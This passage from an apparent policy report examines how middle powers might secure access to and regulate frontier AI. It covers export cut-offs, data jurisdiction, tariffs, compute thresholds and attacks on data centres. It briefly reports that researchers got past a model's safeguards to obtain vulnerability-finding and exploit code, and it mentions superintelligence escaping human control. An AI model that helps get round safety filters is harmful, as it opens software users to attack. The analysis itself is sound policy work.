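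European leaders already urged the United States to share its latest models at the G7 summit in France in June 2026, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026), and von der Leyen appealed to "mutual interest". Forethought thinks such an appeal needs a credible alternative behind it. It argues that if Washington refused access, middle powers should be ready to turn to China and ultimately to sell it chips and chipmaking equipment. It admits that this is far outside what governments would now consider. American export rules might also stop ASML from taking part.

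A weaker alternative already exists, since anyone can use China's open models. A Brussels Times columnist reports that American models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, fell from about 70 to 30 per cent in a year. DeepSeek charges $0.14 for input that would cost $5 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Countries can use these models without changing alliances, but the models would not supply the newest military capabilities, which worry Forethought most.

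Forethought's second stage applies if the United States is becoming dominant anyway. Forethought says middle powers should first demand a pause or slowdown. If Washington refuses, they should demand that American developers train superintelligence to refuse any order to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. The United States could still become as rich as it liked, and would give up only the option of conquest, which Forethought hopes it does not want.

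This resembles the Vassal's Wager, but with a guarantee from the AI instead of the patron's promise. *Demonstrating Restraint*, a 2026 paper on how the United States might reassure other countries, also lists writing sovereignty into model specs as a measure. Model specs are documents in which developers set out how their AI should behave. Publishing such a rule would help somewhat, because breaking it would be embarrassing, but the developer could later rewrite the document and retrain the model.

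Forethought acknowledges this weakness. A binding guarantee would have to survive retraining, new laws, a more powerful successor and a military attack on the data centres where the AI runs. The United States would have to give an AI lasting political and military power, which most Americans would probably find insane. Outsiders would find the guarantee very hard to verify because, beyond inspecting a training run, they would need to know whether people and other AI systems could ever overpower the AI that made the promise. Forethought expects at best a gradual transfer of control, and advises governments to start now by asking to see the specs of models that the American government uses.

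The choice between the two strategies depends mainly on what one expects to go wrong. Someone who expects superintelligence to escape human control should not help either superpower build it faster, because a guarantee of sovereignty is worthless if nobody controls the system that provides it. Someone who thinks developers will probably keep control has more reason to worry about American dominance and to prefer Forethought's bargain, which requires less of middle powers and is less likely to start a war. Both strategies become weaker as the United States pulls ahead, and both depend on suppliers in Asia that did not sign the Call.

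Middle powers can start by asking for model specs, incident reports and notice of large training runs without deciding whether they will later reward or punish Washington. South Korea would have to choose sooner than most, because any threat to withhold memory chips from American data centres would undermine a promise to keep supplying them.

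## What can middle powers not enforce?

A middle power can pass a law on data centres or frontier models and still be unable to enforce it. The operator may have to obey a foreign government first, or the US government may threaten tariffs until the law is dropped. Developers may also reach the same capability with less compute than the law covers. Even without these obstacles, enforcement requires people who can test the models and protect the data centres. The clearest evidence on foreign law comes from June 2026, when an American order cut off users worldwide from two frontier models in one evening.

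### The June 2026 cut-off

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, on 9 June. Fable had strict safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected organisations that look for flaws in important software. On 12 June the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either version. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including its own foreign staff. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

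The government acted on a report from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. Amazon's researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Officials saw a serious security risk. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says every other model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same code. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but if it is right, the order provided very little protection.

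Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it impose a licence requirement on one company immediately, without public consultation. The order covered foreigners in the United States because, under Bureau of Industry and Security rules, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there has made a "deemed export" to that person's country. If a German engineer in San Francisco opens a controlled design file, for example, the file counts as exported to Germany.

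It is doubtful that this rule covers people who only use a model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users send a question and receive an answer, but never see the source code or the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that Commerce had said in three published opinions that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Commerce also cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but applied the licence requirement to foreigners from every country.

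In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) finds the legal framework plausible on its face, but notes that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access. Its members presumably thought the government lacked this power. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later. A company will usually comply with controls before challenging them, so legal doubts give foreign users little protection.

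Anthropic shut both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Internet addresses would not have helped much, because they can only suggest where a user is, and the order covered a German in Boston but not an American in Berlin. Many people also reach a model through their employer's software, which National Law Review warns can send requests from foreign staff automatically. Americans lost access too, including parts of the National Security Agency, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026).

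### Who lost access, and how it ended

British users lost both models. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that Al Carns, an MP and former armed forces minister, said hospitals had been piloting the technology and companies had been testing it. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* also mentions financial firms and government researchers that had built Fable into their work. Fable was three days old, so few of them can have depended on it heavily, but a cut-off after a year of use would do much more harm.

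The order's effect on allied public bodies is less clear. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had just negotiated access to Mythos 5. ENISA began testing the model only in September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, so the order seems only to have delayed its access. BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic's powerful Mythos model* reported in early June that the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security had received an earlier model, Mythos Preview. The order named only the two new models, and Anthropic said the others were unaffected, so the Centre may have kept its access.

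Britain asked the White House for an exemption and was refused. *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* (Ingham, 2026) describes Downing Street officials lobbying across the US administration. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was calmer. *Canadian premier warns AI export ban shows risks of reliance* (Erkul Dayanc, 2026) quotes him as saying that nobody had done anything wrong, but that it would be wrong not to "build out and diversify".

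On 26 June, Commerce let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts their number at more than 100. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic's international partners still had to wait for Mythos while it discussed wider access with the government. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It also promised the US government early access to important new models, staff to help test them and computing power for research. It announced no similar promises to allied governments.

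A commercial contract would not have protected foreign customers, because Anthropic had to obey the order whatever it had promised them. A University of Surrey paper therefore recommends that governments negotiate access guarantees with each other. The German Marshall Fund suggests a transatlantic working group to settle such disputes before they escalate. This might help, but Britain did not lack contacts in June. Buying from a second American company is also weak protection. That same month, OpenAI limited its newest model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the US government's request. For essential services, an open model run on the country's own machines is still a safer backup.

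No middle power could cut off all of an American developer's users. The European Commission can remove a model only from the EU market, and the procedure could take years.

### When host and home states disagree

The United States can also demand data that American companies store abroad. In 2013, American investigators sought emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused, and an appeals court took its side in 2016. In 2018, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires a provider under American jurisdiction to answer a valid warrant for data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it keeps the data.

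This matters to many host countries because American companies run so many of the large data centres outside the United States. In June 2025, a Microsoft executive told the French Senate that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French consent. China's National Intelligence Law similarly requires Chinese companies to cooperate with the security services, as Gupta (2026) notes in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*.

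A host country can forbid a provider to do what the provider's home country demands. EU data protection law restricts transfers that rest only on a foreign court order, so a provider might have to choose between a European fine and contempt of an American court. The CLOUD Act gives providers a special right to challenge some orders that conflict with the law of a country that has a data agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia do. For countries without an agreement, an American judge, who is hardly neutral, weighs the two countries' interests.

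Companies facing conflicting orders tend to obey the government that can hurt them more. In 2018 the EU forbade European companies to comply with renewed American sanctions on Iran. The French oil company Total left its Iranian gas project anyway, because it depended on American banks and investors. Host countries sometimes win. In July 2025, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on it. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft, which was under no American order to suspend the services, restored them within days.

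A host state can stop a training run in a data centre by cutting the power, but it cannot guarantee that a run will continue, because the operator's home state can make the operator close the account. The home state likewise cannot keep a run going if the host is determined to end it. A host that wants to restrain training is therefore in a better position than one that wants guaranteed service.

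The home state could also interfere less openly. Gupta describes a "soft kill switch", in which the state has the provider slow a service down or quietly replace the best model with an older one. She gives no documented case. A customer would find it hard to tell such interference from an ordinary technical fault, though regular tests of speed and accuracy would show that something had changed.

Hosts can avoid some of these conflicts by asking for usage records rather than customers' data. American law generally stops providers from giving the contents of customers' communications directly to foreign governments, but is much looser about account and usage records. A report of which customer used how many chip-hours should therefore be less likely to cause a conflict than a demand for training data or model weights. Customers can protect stored data by keeping the encryption keys themselves,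 though the chips normally have to decrypt the data before processing it.

### Tariffs as an answer to regulation

The United States has threatened trade measures over digital taxes and platform rules for years, and governments have responded differently.

| Government | Measure | American pressure | What the government did |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 3% digital services tax | Threat in 2019 of tariffs up to 100% on $2.4 billion of goods | Delayed collection in 2020, then resumed it |
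| India | 6% levy on online advertising | Threat of broad "reciprocal" tariffs in 2025 | Abolished the levy from April 2025 |
| Canada | 3% digital services tax | Trump ended trade talks on 27 June 2025 | Dropped the tax two days later |
| Britain | 2% digital services tax | Complaints during the 2025 trade talks | Kept the tax in the May 2025 trade deal |
| South Korea | Proposed rules for online platforms | Pressure during the 2025 trade talks | Promised not to discriminate against American companies |
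| EU | Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act | Threats of tariffs and of restrictions on European companies | Kept both laws and fined American companies, but ruled out network usage fees |

Canada and India gave way most clearly. Canada had defended its tax for years and gave it up the day before the first payments were due, probably because it had far more trade at stake than the tax would raise. France and the EU were less exposed and gave up less. But size does not explain everything, because Britain also kept its tax.

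None of these measures was a compute rule, and the evidence on AI law is less clear. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the United States would not accept foreign governments tightening their rules on American technology companies. That August, Trump threatened extra tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against any country with digital taxes or regulations. The threat to restrict chip exports is especially relevant here, since a country that regulates data centres could be left without enough chips for them.

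In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment. American officials had complained about the Act, but so had European companies, and many of the technical standards were late. The Commission also left the main duties on frontier developers in place, so it would be an exaggeration to say that it gave in to US tariff pressure.

Trump has since lost his fastest way to impose tariffs. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers law behind many of his tariffs did not authorise them. Section 301 of the Trade Act, the basis of the threat against France, still allows tariffs, but only after an investigation that takes months, which gives the target time to negotiate or find allies.

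A reporting form for training runs is less likely to provoke US retaliation than a tax, because it costs American companies little and can apply to Chinese, European and domestic developers alike. Washington might still object that the form exposes sensitive information, so the host should ask only for totals and keep them confidential. Punishing one country is also harder when several adopt the same form. The EU has gone further with its Anti-Coercion Instrument, a 2023 law that allows it to restrict trade, services or public contracts in response to economic pressure. It did not use the law in any of the 2025 disputes, so nobody knows whether the threat would work.

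### What a fixed threshold misses

Better algorithms steadily weaken a training-compute threshold. By MIRI's estimate, a given capability needs only about a third as much training compute each year as the year before. If *g* is the yearly improvement and *t* the number of years, then

compute needed later = compute needed now ÷ *g*^*t*

If *g* = 3, a model that needs 10^25 FLOP today would need 10^25 ÷ 9, or about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, in two years. The EU's threshold would then miss new models trained with between 1.1 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, though they would be about as capable as models it covers today, or more so. A developer who stayed just under the threshold could train a model that would take nearly 9 × 10^25 FLOP today.

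The estimate is uncertain because it depends on how researchers measure capability, and because some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. The table shows how much the answer changes with the rate. The last two columns are calculated for a 90-day training run on H100s at 40 per cent utilisation.

| Yearly improvement | Compute for the same capability after two years | Chips needed | Site power |
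|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 800 | 1.1 MW |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 360 | 0.5 MW |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 90 | 0.12 MW |

At the threefold rate, the site would need half a megawatt, the threshold for Norway's data centre register. With newer B200 chips, it would need only about 0.33 megawatts and would not have to register. These figures are for training. A regulator should not use the falling price of running a finished model to adjust a training threshold, because that price also falls for other reasons, such as cheaper chips and competition between companies.

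Lowering the threshold every year would keep it covering the same capability, but would conflict with another common aim, which is to cover only models at the frontier. To keep covering the same capability, the EU's threshold would have to fall to 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP in two years. To cover only frontier models, whose training compute has been growing about fivefold a year, it would have to rise to 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, more than 200 times as high. A government using a single threshold therefore has to choose between monitoring only the leading developers and monitoring everyone who can build something dangerous.

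Developers can also train across several sites, so that no single site attracts attention. In newer methods, each site works alone for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their results, so slow connections are less of an obstacle. The total FLOP stays the same, and so does the legal duty. So far this is a smaller problem than better algorithms. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so a model with 10 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1 per cent of the EU's threshold.

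Heavier computing at the point of use may matter more. Suppose a model below the threshold succeeds at a task once in 20 attempts, and the attempts are independent. Its chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − 0.95^*n*

which passes 95 per cent at 59 attempts. This works well where a computer can check the answers, as when an attacker tries out code against a copy of the target software. It works much less well in biology, where checking one answer may take weeks in a laboratory.

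Downloadable models are the hardest to control. DeepSeek-V3, available to anyone since December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At roughly six FLOP per parameter per token, its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25. It can run on one server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, which draws about as much power as a few electric ovens. A data centre register will not include a server that small, and courts cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

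The June episode is a more recent example. Anthropic found that other models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit code as Fable. Moonshot has released earlier Kimi models for download. The American order therefore cut foreign users off from one source of the capability while a Chinese source remained available.

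Thresholds still work for the narrower purpose of identifying the most capable new models. These will probably stay well above 10^25 FLOP, because the leading developers have the most compute as well as the best algorithms. A host could set a low threshold for a simple notice, or require chip-hour reports, and keep expensive duties for the largest developers. Neither measure would control a model that people have already downloaded. Governments can then only limit the damage, for example by repairing vulnerable software and prosecuting people who misuse the model.

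### Staff and access to models

Britain's AI Security Institute is the best-funded government body that regularly evaluates leading models, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Most middle powers have no comparable team. The European Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they also worked on research funding and encouraging companies to use AI. Governments have to recruit people whom AI companies pay far more, and a small country may lose its whole evaluation team if two people accept other jobs.

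Money does not guarantee access to AI models. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that in September 2026, Britain's safety testing institute missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model for the first time. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a week earlier. Bloomberg then reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models until American authorities judged them secure.

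Rozen reports in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* that Washington reversed this policy in October. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he was confident the institute could test the latest models, but added that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Britain had lobbied for the change, and developers value its experts' work. Anthropic, for instance, had used the institute to test Fable's safeguards before launch. Kenya or Chile would have much less expertise to offer.

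A legal right to test models helps only partly. The EU has had one since August 2026 for models on its market, but a developer can keep a model out of Europe. If the US government forbids the developer to share the model, a European fine may not persuade the developer to share it. Governments can still test downloadable models and those already on sale without special permission. They would learn about dangerous capabilities later than Britain does, but early enough to warn hospitals and banks.

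American companies also supply other evidence inspectors would need. Gupta reports that Planet Labs, an American satellite company, agreed at the White House's request to withhold images of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone indefinitely. Middle powers that planned to use commercial satellite images to find undeclared data centres could lose access in the same way. European satellites would partly protect them against this.

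### Drone strikes on data centres

The war between the United States and Iran, which began in February 2026, led to the first publicly confirmed military strikes on commercial AI infrastructure. Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, according to Gupta. Amazon reported damage to three sites and advised customers to move their work to other regions.

Few host countries can reliably protect a data centre from military attack. Gulf states depend heavily on American-made air defences. Large campuses are also easy to find and hard to move, and their transformers and cooling equipment may take months or years to replace. Cloud companies usually spread each region over several buildings so that one fire doesn't stop the service, but an attacker with enough drones can hit more than one building. The five-gigawatt campus planned in Abu Dhabi would put an unusual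 amount of the world's compute within range of Iran.

Such attacks also weaken regulation. Once a customer moves its work to another country, the original host can no longer inspect that work, and the host's register is out of date within hours. Hosts could require operators to report where emergency copies go and arrange in advance to share records with the countries that receive them.

Middle powers should also know which data centre tenants do military work. Under the laws of war, a civilian building can become a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. A data centre that serves both a hospital and a foreign army may therefore put the hospital's systems at risk. Keeping military and civilian work in separate buildings would reduce the legal risk, though an attacker may not respect the distinction.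 Spreading essential services over several smaller sites would help more, but those sites cost more to run and inspect.

### Which tasks can a state do alone?

A state can enforce a rule by itself when the people and equipment it needs are on its own territory. To enforce other rules, it needs help from neighbours or allies, and for some it needs help from the government that controls the developer.

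| Enforcement task | Who must cooperate | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Register sites, chips, power use and direct customers | The host state alone | Small sites and hidden tenants |
| Refuse a grid connection or cut the power | The host state alone | Other users in the building lose service |
| Control how public bodies use AI | Any state alone | Staff who use unapproved tools |
| Prosecute false declarations about chips | The transit state, often with foreign evidence | Proving that someone lied |
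| Detect a training run split across borders | Host states together | Different records and customer names |
| Resist tariff threats | A large bloc or several states together | Members that make separate deals |
| Move essential services after an attack | The host and a partner with spare capacity | Cost, and loss of control over the data |
| Test an unreleased frontier model | The developer, with Washington's or Beijing's consent | Access can end without notice |
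| Keep a foreign model available in a dispute | The developer's home government | A new export control |
| Limit frontier training | Washington and Beijing | Neither has agreed to a limit |

Some tasks fall into different categories for different countries. The EU can act alone to fine a developer because its market is large, while Chile would probably need partners.

Cutting the power ranks first in the table only if the aim is to stop work at one site. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training so they can restart after a fault. Such a copy of a trillion-parameter model might take up about 14 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second connection can send abroad in under 20 minutes. The developer could then resume training in any country with enough free chips. To end a training run rather than just move it, the host country needs an agreement with the countries where the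 run could restart.
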